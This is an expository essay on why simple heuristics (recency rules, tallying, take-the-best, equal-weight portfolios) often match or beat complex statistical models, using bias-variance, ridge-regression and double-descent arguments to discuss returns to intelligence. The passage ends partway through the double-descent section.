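# Where extra computation fails to improve decisions, and what that means for returns to intelligence

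## Heuristics, prediction error and returns to intelligence

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Outfielders use one to run to where a ball will land, and doctors use others to decide who needs an X-ray. Since the 1970s, psychologists and statisticians have tested such rules against methods that use more data and calculation. The more elaborate method often wins, but in a fair number of tests it ties or loses. These results bear on how much decisions improve when the decider gets better at thinking.

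A clothing retailer that posts catalogues to past customers wants to avoid sending them to people who will never buy again. Its managers can use the rule of thumb that anyone who has bought nothing for nine months is inactive. Or they can use the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates purchase and dropout rates from past data and uses them to calculate the probability that each customer is still active. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested both on real customer records. *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) reports that the rule classified 83% of the clothing retailer's customers correctly and the model 75%. *Recency: Prediction with Smart Data* (Artinger, Kozodi, Wangenheim and colleagues, 2018) reports that across 60 data sets, the rule had the best average accuracy but came first in only 60% of them. The model used everything the rule used and more. Why didn't the extra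 computation improve accuracy for the clothing retailer, and would a cleverer analyst or a much more capable AI have done better with the same records?

### Four inputs to a decision

Part of the trouble is that "extra work" can mean several things. Information is what the decision-maker can observe, here the dates and sizes of past purchases. A prior is the set of assumptions built into a method before it uses any data from the problem at hand. Extra computation is more processing of the same information, through a more complex model, a wider or deeper search, or longer reasoning. Power to act is what the decision-maker can do after thinking, such as mailing a catalogue, changing a price or running a trial.

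The managers' rule uses more information than it appears to. The model's input included every record that the rule used, but not the nine-month threshold. That number came from experienced managers, and it works as a very strong prior that only recency matters. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved something similar for two well-known heuristics, tallying (counting the reasons on each side) and take-the-best (going by the best single reason that separates the options). Both are equivalent to Bayesian inference, the updating of prior beliefs by data, in the limit of infinitely strong priors. Priors of intermediate strength did better in their tests, and they conclude that discarding information is never optimal if limits on computing are set aside. So when a heuristic wins, the reason may be its assumptions rather than its saving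 in computation.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, count searching for information, computing and taking time all as "effort" because they typically go together, but they can vary separately. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, report that about 60% of people living in the United States in one sample correctly said that Detroit has more inhabitants than Milwaukee, compared with 80–90% of British and German respondents. Many of the Europeans had never heard of Milwaukee and could pick the name they recognised. They did better with less information, or arguably with different information, since whether a city is known in Europe is itself a clue to its size. Less thinking time helped expert golfers, who putted better with three seconds than with as long as they liked, but it did not help novices. Putting is a practised movement, so this result is probably weak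 evidence about forecasting.

In investment, splitting money equally among the options has performed about as well as Harry Markowitz's mathematical method for choosing a portfolio. Neth and Gigerenzer attribute this to the estimates that go into Markowitz's method, and they explicitly rule out the complexity of its calculations as the cause. If they are right, a faster computer would not have improved the method's results.

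### Returns to intelligence

Returns to intelligence are how much results improve, in a given kind of decision, when the decision-maker's cognitive ability rises and the other inputs stay fixed. The idea comes from economics. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. He wants people to ask of each task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

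How much extra intelligence would help varies a great deal between fields. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. By contrast, he thinks a shortage of insight delayed the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. His explanation seems partly right, though biologists also spent some of those years finding out how the system works.

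Besides missing data, Amodei lists the speed of the outside world, chaotic systems, constraints from people and institutions, and physical law as limits on what intelligence can do. In the long run he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these, for instance by inventing experiments that need no live animals. A reader on LessWrong thought even this was too cautious, arguing that nobody can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI could put many times more intellectual labour into a topic than civilisation ever has. This objection is strong over decades but weaker against a claim about how much a little more intelligence would help with today's data and laboratories.

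"Limited returns" can also stand for three different claims:

- Returns diminish: each step up in ability adds less than the step before, but still adds something. Accuracy might go 70%, 80%, 85%, 87%.
- Returns stop: past some point more ability adds nothing, as in 70%, 80%, 80%.
- Returns turn negative: past some point more ability makes results worse, as in 70%, 80%, 76%.

Evidence that returns to intelligence diminish does not show that they fall to zero, and it depends on the measure used. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but halves the number of errors. Arguments about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, depend on the returns in AI research in particular.

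Negative returns are the hardest kind to establish for intelligence itself. An analyst clever enough to notice that the nine-month rule beats the model can use the rule. When a simple method beats a complex one, the result is therefore evidence about the methods, and only sometimes about the ability of the person choosing between them. But choosing also requires evidence, and a brilliant analyst with very few records may be unable to tell which method will do better.

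### Accuracy, effort and less-is-more

The older explanation of heuristics is that people use them to save effort, at the expense of accuracy. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Neth and Gigerenzer point out that many readers took this as settling for worse answers to save time, whereas Simon thought people had no better option in an uncertain world. Later theories made the trade-off explicit. George Stigler's theory of search has people stop looking when the expected cost of looking further exceeds the expected benefit. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1993) described people as choosing among strategies by weighing accuracy against effort.

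Looking things up takes time, and if information and calculation were free, it seems that using them could only help. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave recorded observations unused.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his coauthor Brighton argue that there is typically a point past which more information or computation lowers accuracy, even when it is free. This is called a less-is-more effect. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer 2019) defines it more strictly, as a case where one strategy predicts better than another while using only a proper subset of the other's information. On Gigerenzer's account, accuracy generally rises with effort and then falls, in an upside-down U, so he does not claim that the least information is best.

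Good and Gigerenzer can both be right, because Good's argument is about a reasoner who gives every observation its correct weight, while Gigerenzer's examples are about methods that have to estimate the weights from limited data and can get them wrong.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

Gigerenzer uses a distinction from economics to explain when to expect the effect. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called uncertainty "risk" when it can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. Roulette is an example of risk, and choosing whom to marry is an example of uncertainty. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Firms can plan for measurable risk, so it produces no profit under perfect competition, and Knight concluded that profit comes from the unmeasurable kind.

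Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, drew a related line in 1954. A small world, for Savage, is a situation in which the decider can list all the possible future states and all the consequences of acting in each. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and thought it beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess, in a passage that Gigerenzer quotes. ("Large world", now the usual opposite, is a later term of the economist Ken Binmore's.)

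Gigerenzer puts both chess and the picnic outside small worlds and recommends heuristics for both, but they fail the test for different reasons. Chess has roughly 10^120 possible games, too many for anyone to examine, but its rules are complete and a deeper search covers more of those games. Nobody can list everything that could happen at the picnic, so a faster computer has nothing to search. Returns to intelligence are therefore much higher in chess than in planning the picnic.

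Gigerenzer accepts the trade-off between accuracy and effort in situations of risk, where one can calculate the best choice. He thinks it need not hold under uncertainty, and he treats risk and uncertainty as poles of a continuum, with most real problems somewhere between. But simple rules can outperform more complex ones even when the world is stable and the samples are random, as long as the decision-maker has to estimate something.

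### Where prediction error comes from

Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves on an average Saturday, give or take chance variation with a standard deviation of 10. The baker wants to forecast next Saturday's sales and doesn't know the figure of 100. Statisticians split the expected squared error of any such forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + (bias)² + variance

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available to it. Here it is 10² = 100, because sales would vary even if the baker knew the true average. Bias is the error a method makes on average because its assumptions do not match the world. Variance is the error that arises because a method's fit depends on the sample of data used. These three parts sum to the total error because chance variation next Saturday has nothing to do with which past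 Saturdays the baker saw, and the sample-to-sample deviations from the method's average prediction average out to zero.

| Forecast | Irreducible error | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 94 | 100 | 36 | 0 | 136 |
| Average of the last two Saturdays | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Halfway between those two forecasts | 100 | 9 | 12.5 | 121.5 |
| Average of the last ten Saturdays | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

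The fixed guess of 94 is wrong by six loaves on average, yet it is more accurate than an unbiased average of two Saturdays. With three Saturdays, the variance of the average falls to about 33 and the average becomes more accurate than the guess. The halfway forecast beats both the guess and the average, but only because 94 was a decent guess. This is the kind of result Parpart and colleagues had in mind. If the baker's rule had been "always 70", the halfway forecast would have had an expected squared error of 337.5.

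Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern when they fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Polynomials of higher degree matched the sample better, but predictions of other days were best at degree 4 and got worse beyond that. They then made up a climate whose true curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted it better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could take the right shape.

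Extra computation cannot reduce the irreducible error, but new information can. A weather forecast, for example, might explain some of the difference between the bakery's good and bad Saturdays, which would shrink the error that was irreducible without it. Computation can help most with squared bias, because it allows a richer model that can take the right shape. But a richer model usually has more variance, and variance mainly falls with more data, which computation cannot supply. Computation can still help indirectly, by averaging many fitted models or by testing on spare data how much weight to give a prior.

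### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, and the Brier score is the usual measure of their accuracy. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a manager gives a customer a 70% chance of buying again, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the customer buys and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the customer doesn't.

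Suppose 70% is the correct probability given everything anyone could know about such customers. Over many of them, the manager's squared error will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, and better reasoning can't reduce it without new information. Any other stated probability p adds (p − 0.7)² to the average. A manager who always says 90% therefore averages 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%.

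## Simple rules against fitted models when data are few

The baker had to estimate only one number, but most predictions combine several pieces of evidence, called cues, and each cue needs a weight. A statistician can estimate the weights from past cases or use a cruder rule that skips most of that work.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Suppose you have to say which of two towns is larger, and you know the populations of five other towns. These towns are invented, and a 1 means the town has the feature.

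| Town | Population | Football team | University | Trade fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 600,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 400,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 200,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein set out in 1996, starts by ranking the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it predicts correctly, among those it separates. The football team separates six of the ten pairs, and the town with the team is larger in all six, so its validity is 100%. The town with the trade fair is larger in five pairs out of six (83%), and the town with the university in four out of six (67%). To compare two new towns, the rule checks the cues in that order, stops at the first one on which the towns differ, and picks the town that has the feature. If no cue separates them, the choice is a guess.

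Tallying gives every cue one vote and chooses the town with more votes. It needs to know only which way each cue points.

Suppose one new town, X, has only a football team, while another, Y, has a university and a trade fair. Take-the-best picks X based on the football team alone. Tallying picks Y because it has two features to X's one.

The standard method that uses everything is multiple regression, which finds the weights that minimise the squared errors on the known cases. For these five towns it gives:

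population in thousands = 100 + 700 (football team) + 300 (university) − 200 (trade fair)

This formula fits all five towns exactly and, like take-the-best, predicts that X is larger. But it also predicts minus 100,000 inhabitants for a new town with only a trade fair. The trade fair's weight is negative entirely because of C and D, which differ only in that cue. If D had 450,000 people instead of 200,000, the weight would be +50. The validities would also change, making the trade fair's equal to the football team's, but no cue would switch direction.

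### The contest over 20 environments

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran this sort of comparison on 20 real data sets, which they called environments. The methods had to say which of two schools had the higher dropout rate, which stretch of highway had more accidents, or which of two people had more body fat. Each method learned from half of the data and then judged pairs from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

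| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it, but its accuracy (guessing would get 50%) fell by nine percentage points on new data, while the other methods lost four each. Regression's accuracy fell much more in the school dropout environment, from 72% to 54%, while take-the-best's fell from 65% to 60%, according to Collins in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*.

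Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that before presenting this result, they asked audiences of decision theorists to guess it. The experienced ones put take-the-best 5 to 10 points behind regression, and no one guessed that it would win.

Still, three points is a small margin, and regression was handicapped by receiving only yes-or-no cues, even where the data contained actual quantities. With quantitative cues, regression and take-the-best tied at 76%, as Collins points out in a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the book that reported the contest. Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another and need far more computation, later beat take-the-best by three points on new data. So the contest shows that ordinary regression, at least without a penalty on large weights such as ridge regression applies, was a poor way to use extra computation in these environments,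 not that the extra computation was useless.

The environments were also small. Only two had more than 100 objects, and many had between 10 and 30. With 20 objects, regression is fitted to 10, hardly more than the average number of cues. Half of the data sets came from a textbook on applied regression, so they probably weren't chosen to make regression look bad. But textbook data sets tend to be small, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods compare on large ones.

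In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested how take-the-best performs as the data grow, using the task of comparing German cities by size. They ran it against a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to old ones, and a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best won or tied when it could learn from up to 40% of the cities, and lost when it could learn from more. However, Chater's team tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which rewards memorising. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and tested only on unseen cities, take-the-best beat its rivals at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this was the usual result across 20 data sets. There are few large German cities, though, so even the largest samples in the city comparison were far smaller than what would now be called a large data set.

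One of Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparisons nearly isolates the effect of extra computation. Take-the-best ranks each cue on its own. A more careful version re-ranks the remaining cues after each step, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. In the invented table, the football team cue leaves four pairs undecided. The university cue separates three of these and is right each time, while the trade fair cue separates two and is right once. The careful version therefore moves the university ahead of the trade fair, based on five comparisons.

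Both versions use the same cues and data, and both produce a simple ranking. The more careful version does more calculation and fits known cases better. But in the city task, it predicted new cases less accurately than the other version, at about the level of the neural network and the decision trees.

This less-is-more effect is real, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built two artificial environments where they knew the true relationships. In one, the cues were unrelated to each other and their importance fell so steeply that each outweighed all the later ones together, as weights of 4, 2 and 1 do. In theory, take-the-best has no bias there, yet the careful version predicted better. In the other, every cue was as closely related to the answer as it could be, but some cues separated more pairs than others, and plain take-the-best predicted better. In both cases,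 nearly all of the difference came from variance. So we can't predict that a heuristic will win just because its assumptions fit the world.

### Why equal weights can win

Tallying had succeeded before the contest. In the early 1970s Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took regression formulas and replaced the weights with random numbers between 0 and 1, giving each the correct sign. In all four of their data sets, these formulas predicted better than human judges who had the same data. Distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes that the results were impossible, and the first journal rejected the paper as premature.

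Dawes returned to the subject in 1979 with a paper on "improper linear models", his term for formulas whose weights have not been optimised. They outperformed clinicians' judgments and did surprisingly well against formulas with weights estimated from the data, as Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* recounts. The early comparisons with regression were slightly uneven, because the researchers tested regression on new data but did not do the same for equal weights. The 1999 contest tested both the same way, and tallying still scored a point higher.

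A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of k cues plus noise with variance s², and we have n past cases. Only the error above the irreducible error matters here.

Start with regression. The noise in the n past cases has a total expected square of n·s². It is equally likely to push the data in any direction, and there are n independent directions. A formula with k free weights can bend in k of them, so it absorbs k·s² of the noise as though it were signal. Spread over n cases, this gives

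added error of regression ≈ k·s²/n

For k = 1, this is the same as the baker's average, whose variance was 100 divided by the number of Saturdays. Each extra weight adds about the same amount.

Equal weights leave only one number to estimate, the common size of the weights, and this costs about s²/n. But the true weights are rarely equal. The rule therefore also carries a squared bias, B, that no amount of data removes:

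added error of equal weights ≈ B + s²/n

The two are equal when k·s²/n = B + s²/n, which gives

n = (k − 1)·s²/B

With five cues, s² = 1 and B = 0.1, the crossover is at 4 × 1/0.1 = 40 cases.

| Past cases | Added error, regression | Added error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The approximation slightly favors regression, because new cases can have combinations of cues that the old ones lacked. If the cues follow a normal distribution, the exact crossover for these numbers is 46.

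The formula also explains a 1975 finding by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who concluded that equal weights do well when the cues explain half or less of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated. The first condition means s² is large, and the second means n is small. Correlated cues make B small, because if two cues nearly always agree, it hardly matters how the weight is divided between them. These conditions are common in medicine, hiring and social science, but rare in tasks such as recognising photographs.

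Computing speed does not enter the formula. Regression already finds the best-fitting weights exactly, and finding them faster changes neither n nor s². A clever statistician can instead look for a method between equal weights and regression, like the baker's halfway forecast. Ridge regression and models pretrained on other data are both ways of doing this. The crossover therefore shows only when equal weights beat regression, not when further thinking stops being useful.

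### When simple rules tie with plenty of data

A shortage of data doesn't explain some of the best-known victories of simple rules, such as that of the nine-month rule for spotting inactive customers. Wübben and von Wangenheim studied an airline and an online CD shop as well as the clothing retailer. Gigerenzer reports that the rule was more accurate than the Pareto/NBD model at the airline (77% against 74%) and that a six-month version tied with the model at the CD shop. The managers' rules also did at least as well on the other practical tasks, except for forecasting the total purchases of the whole customer base.

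Artinger and colleagues then looked for the reason in 60 data sets, 24 of them from retail and the rest from areas such as weather, sport and crime. They compared the rule with stronger models than before, including logistic regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The average data set had more than 2,000 customers, patients, teams or the like, each with its own history. The rule's lead was no smaller in the larger sets, although it should have been if lack of data were the explanation. The lead depended instead on whether the other variables added anything to recency. In 42 of the 60 sets, recency was the most important variable, and a random forest that used only recency did about as well as one that used every variable.

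The scoring may have helped the rule. Artinger and colleagues scored each method by the average of its success rates on active and inactive cases, but the statistical models classified a case as active only when its estimated probability passed 50%. Where most cases are inactive, that cut-off makes a model miss many of the active ones. Artinger and colleagues say that the best cut-offs gave qualitatively the same results, but they don't give the figures.

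Other marketing researchers have found the opposite. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts using MCMC, maximum likelihood, and heuristics* reports that the fitted models beat the heuristics at predicting how much each customer would buy, picking out the future top customers, and identifying active customers, the task where the rule had done so well. Even where the rule wins, Pareto/NBD may be a weak model to compare it with. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017), a conference talk, suggests that standard models of this kind do badly because they leave out direct marketing and regular buying patterns. For example, by October the nine-month rule classes a customer who shops only each December as inactive. A model that assumes random timing will also give a lower chance that this customer is active, while a model that can learn a yearly rhythm will predict another December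 purchase, so the shop will send the catalogue. I'd guess that which method does best depends a good deal on what the shop sells.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) showed that a similar recency rule forecast flu better than the big-data system Google Flu Trends, but changing conditions explain much of that result.

Bail decisions give a cleaner example of a simple rule tying with a fitted model when data are abundant. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) uses 165,000 cases from a large American city in which a judge had to release a defendant or set bail. The researchers trained a random forest on 64 features to predict who would fail to appear in court, and made a checklist from just two, age and earlier failures to appear. A defendant aged 21 to 25 scores 6 points and one aged 31 to 50 scores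 2, and a single earlier failure adds 6. If judges release everyone below 10.5 points, a 22-year-old with one earlier failure has 12 points and faces bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record has 8 and is released.

The checklist performed almost identically to the random forest. Jung and colleagues estimate that judges who used it could release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share failing to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. These estimates rely partly on a model because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. They also tried the same method on 22 public data sets and found the simple rules competitive in many of them.

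This tie probably arose because the other 62 features contained little about flight risk that age and past behaviour didn't already reveal. The variance formula can't explain it, because training on the released defendants in a third of the cases still provided roughly 38,000 examples. With that many, even a regression on all 64 features would have an added error of less than 0.2% of the noise variance. If so, a cleverer analysis of the same files would help very little, while a new fact, such as whether the defendant has a way to get to court, might help a lot.

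The checklist is also simple only for the person using it. To build it, Jung and colleagues ran a logistic regression on thousands of cases, rescaled the weights and rounded them to whole numbers. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a hospital decision tree that sorts heart attack patients using at most three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat. It was more accurate than some complex statistical methods, but they note that constructing such a tree can take a lot of computing. When a simple rule does well, it may therefore depend on computation done long before anyone uses it.

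### Splitting money equally

Around the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. Finance researchers call the general rule 1/N, because it puts the same share into each of N assets. Harry Markowitz's alternative, mean-variance optimisation, finds the mix of assets with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. Markowitz won a Nobel prize for it and then, according to Gigerenzer, used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

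Markowitz's method is optimal if its inputs are right. It needs an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Investors have to estimate all of them from past prices.

A small mistake in the inputs can produce an enormous one in the portfolio. In DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, the example is two assets that both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The right answer is obviously half in each. For two assets with equal volatility, the optimal shares are proportional to

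m₁ − r·m₂ and m₂ − r·m₁

where m₁ and m₂ are the expected returns and r is the correlation. With the true values both expressions equal 0.0008, and the split is even. Now suppose that an investor overestimates the first return as 9%. The expressions become 0.0108 and −0.0091, and after scaling them to add up to 100%, the method recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. In other words, the investor should sell short more than five times their wealth to buy more of an asset that is no better.

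With these volatilities, the gap between the two assets' average returns over ten years has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so an error of one point is quite ordinary. Checking prices every day instead of every month improves the estimates of risk but does little for the estimates of average return, whose precision depends mainly on how many years the record covers.

DeMiguel and colleagues tested what this does to real portfolios. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Here are three of the data sets, with "hindsight" meaning that the optimiser had the whole record in advance:

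| Assets | Optimised, hindsight | Optimised, real time | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US portfolios by company size and value, with four factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column shows that portfolios much better than 1/N existed, but estimation error more than wiped out the gain. For the international indexes, the optimiser's recommended share for the world index varied between −80,009% and +256,461%.

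People in finance had known about the plain method's faults for decades, so the researchers also tested many of the repairs. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, the published version (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compared 14 models on seven data sets. Some models shrank the estimates towards a common value, some ruled out short selling, and others minimised risk without using expected returns. None was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio, on the risk-free return that an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading required.

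Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Analysts normally use five or ten years. As in the crossover formula, optimisation needs so much data because there are many numbers to estimate, the data are very noisy and the simple rule isn't far from the best. Optimisation did comparatively well in the one data set with only three assets.

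Gigerenzer has told general readers that with fifty funds, the complex method needs about five hundred years of data to beat the simple one. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind this claim is messier. The figure depends on how much better the truly best portfolio is than an equal split, which varies between markets, and some of the repaired models beat 1/N on individual data sets. DeMiguel and colleagues say they used 1/N as a baseline and were not recommending it. They want researchers to work harder on estimating expected returns, for instance by using known regularities in how particular kinds of assets behave. Any resulting gain would come from better information and assumptions.

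Many researchers have since claimed to beat 1/N with new portfolios. These claims have the same selection problem as those for the heuristics, because a method can look good due to the few data sets its inventor happened to choose. For this reason, Bowei Li designed a test of 13 such methods on many data sets. In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) retested DeMiguel's strategies on data updated to 2023, including the 2008 crash and the pandemic. They subtracted trading costs and added a newer strategy, equal risk contribution, which sets the shares so that each asset adds the same amount of risk.

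Again, no strategy beat 1/N on every data set and measure, but more strategies than before beat it on some. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to more volatile markets. Equal risk contribution had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in three of the six data sets, though never by more than about 0.04, and a significantly lower one in another. Plain mean-variance optimisation had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on a set of 24 portfolios, against 0.19 for 1/N. With 78 comparisons of Sharpe ratios in the table, a few would look significant by luck, but this one had a p-value of 0.001 and is hard to dismiss. On US industries, the same method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06, against 0.22 for 1/N. Longer data windows and less frequent trading didn't produce a consistent winner either.

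I read this as evidence that it is possible to beat 1/N but hard to know in advance how. For example, the strategy that ignores expected returns and minimises risk scored 0.30 on a set of 21 US portfolios, against 0.19 for 1/N. On Gelmini and Uberti's set of 24, which adds three portfolios to the same 21, the strategy scored −0.33.

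## How better assumptions and borrowed data help complex models

With data from two Saturdays, the baker's best forecast was halfway between a fixed guess and the average. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, makes the same kind of compromise for a formula with many weights. Ridge regression helps explain why tallying and take-the-best did well, and why a complex method with good assumptions can usually do better.

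### Ridge regression and extreme priors

Where ordinary regression minimises only the squared errors on past cases, ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

(sum of squared errors on past cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the sample has less influence on them. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero. If the noise in the outcomes has variance σ² and the prior has variance η², the right penalty is θ = σ²/η², so the weights should be shrunk more when the data are noisier.

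Zero is an odd place to shrink to, though. Before seeing any data, nobody expects the quality of the materials to have no bearing on the quality of a house. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, therefore shrink the weights towards those of a heuristic:

(sum of squared errors on past cases) + θ × (sum of squared gaps between the weights and the heuristic's weights)

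Take two uncorrelated cues on the same scale, and 20 past cases for which regression gives weights of 7 and 1. Tallying treats the cues equally, and the single weight that fits best for both is 4. Each new weight is then an average of the fitted weight, counted 20 times, and the number 4, counted θ times:

| Penalty θ | Weight of cue 1 | Weight of cue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (regression) | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
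| 180 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Infinite (tallying) | 4 | 4 |

With 200 past cases and θ = 20, the weights would be about 6.7 and 1.3. As data accumulate, they outweigh the prior, whereas tallying still gives both cues the same weight after a million cases.

Parpart and colleagues derive tallying in a different way. They assume that the direction of each cue is known, so their prior for its weight is half of a bell curve, covering only values with the right sign. As they make this curve narrower, the weights get smaller and the data matter less. In the limit, every weight has the same expected size, about 0.8 times the width of the curve, regardless of the past cases. A choice between two options depends only on which has the larger total, so with equal weights the model just counts the cues favouring each option. Their second model penalises any use of the correlations between cues. With an infinite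 penalty, it weights each cue separately, and if it then uses the strongest cue that separates the options, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

They tried both models on the 20 data sets of the 1999 contest, and in every one a moderate prior predicted new cases better than the heuristic did. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when they fixed the direction of each cue in advance. They conclude that regression had lost in earlier comparisons because it sometimes got a direction wrong, as it did with the negative weight for trade fairs in the invented towns. In their reanalysis of house prices, more data also helped regression, which lost to take-the-best with 20 training cases but beat it with 100.

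Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength by measuring accuracy on the test cases, but a forecaster with 15 past cases has to choose θ without that information, and a bad choice could wipe out the gain. Shrinking towards a heuristic reduces this risk, because even a penalty that is far too large leaves the forecaster with a sensible rule. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained their models on 50 comparisons at a time. At very high penalties, ordinary ridge regression fell to chance, while the versions that shrank towards tallying or take-the-best held up across the 20 data sets. Shrinking towards a scrambled copy of the regression weights gave no such protection, so the benefit depends on what the weights shrink towards.

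Ignoring information therefore seems to be a crude way of having a good prior. Parpart and colleagues' conclusion that ignoring information is never optimal assumes a correctly specified Bayesian model, so a manager who doesn't know the right prior may still be better off with the nine-month rule.

### Double descent

By the formula k·s²/n, each extra weight adds error. Yet large neural networks often fit their training data almost exactly and still predict well. Statisticians used to infer that a model with more weights than data must predict badly, because it can fit every past case exactly. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak at about the point where the number of weights equals the number of cases, and then falls again.

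At the peak in error, only one set of weights fits every past case, and those weights are usually huge. Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets fit, and the standard procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) attributes the second fall in error to the growing choice of sets, which lets the procedure find smaller weights that still fit perfectly.

Suppose the bakery sells 10 more loaves than usual one Saturday by chance, and a model must fit those extra sales exactly using features that are each randomly +1 or −1. With one feature, the weight is 10, and the model predicts a deviation of 10 loaves, up or down, for every later Saturday. With 100 features, each weight has a size of 0.1. Their contributions add up to 10 on that first Saturday but mostly cancel on any other, so the predicted deviation is typically about 1. With 10,000 features it is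 about 0.1, so the model still fits the chance sales exactly, but they barely affect its later predictions.

Unfortunately, real patterns cancel too. If a street fair caused the extra 10 loaves, and one of the 10,000 features recorded street fairs, that feature's weight would be 0.001 instead of 10.

Trevor Hastie and colleagues worked out the size of both effects for features that are unrelated to each other, and Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, apply their theory to the stock market. Let γ be the number of features per past case. Fitting the noise adds an error of σ²·γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) when it is above 1. Above 1 the model also misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the signal. With σ² = 1:

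| Features per past case | Error from fitting noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

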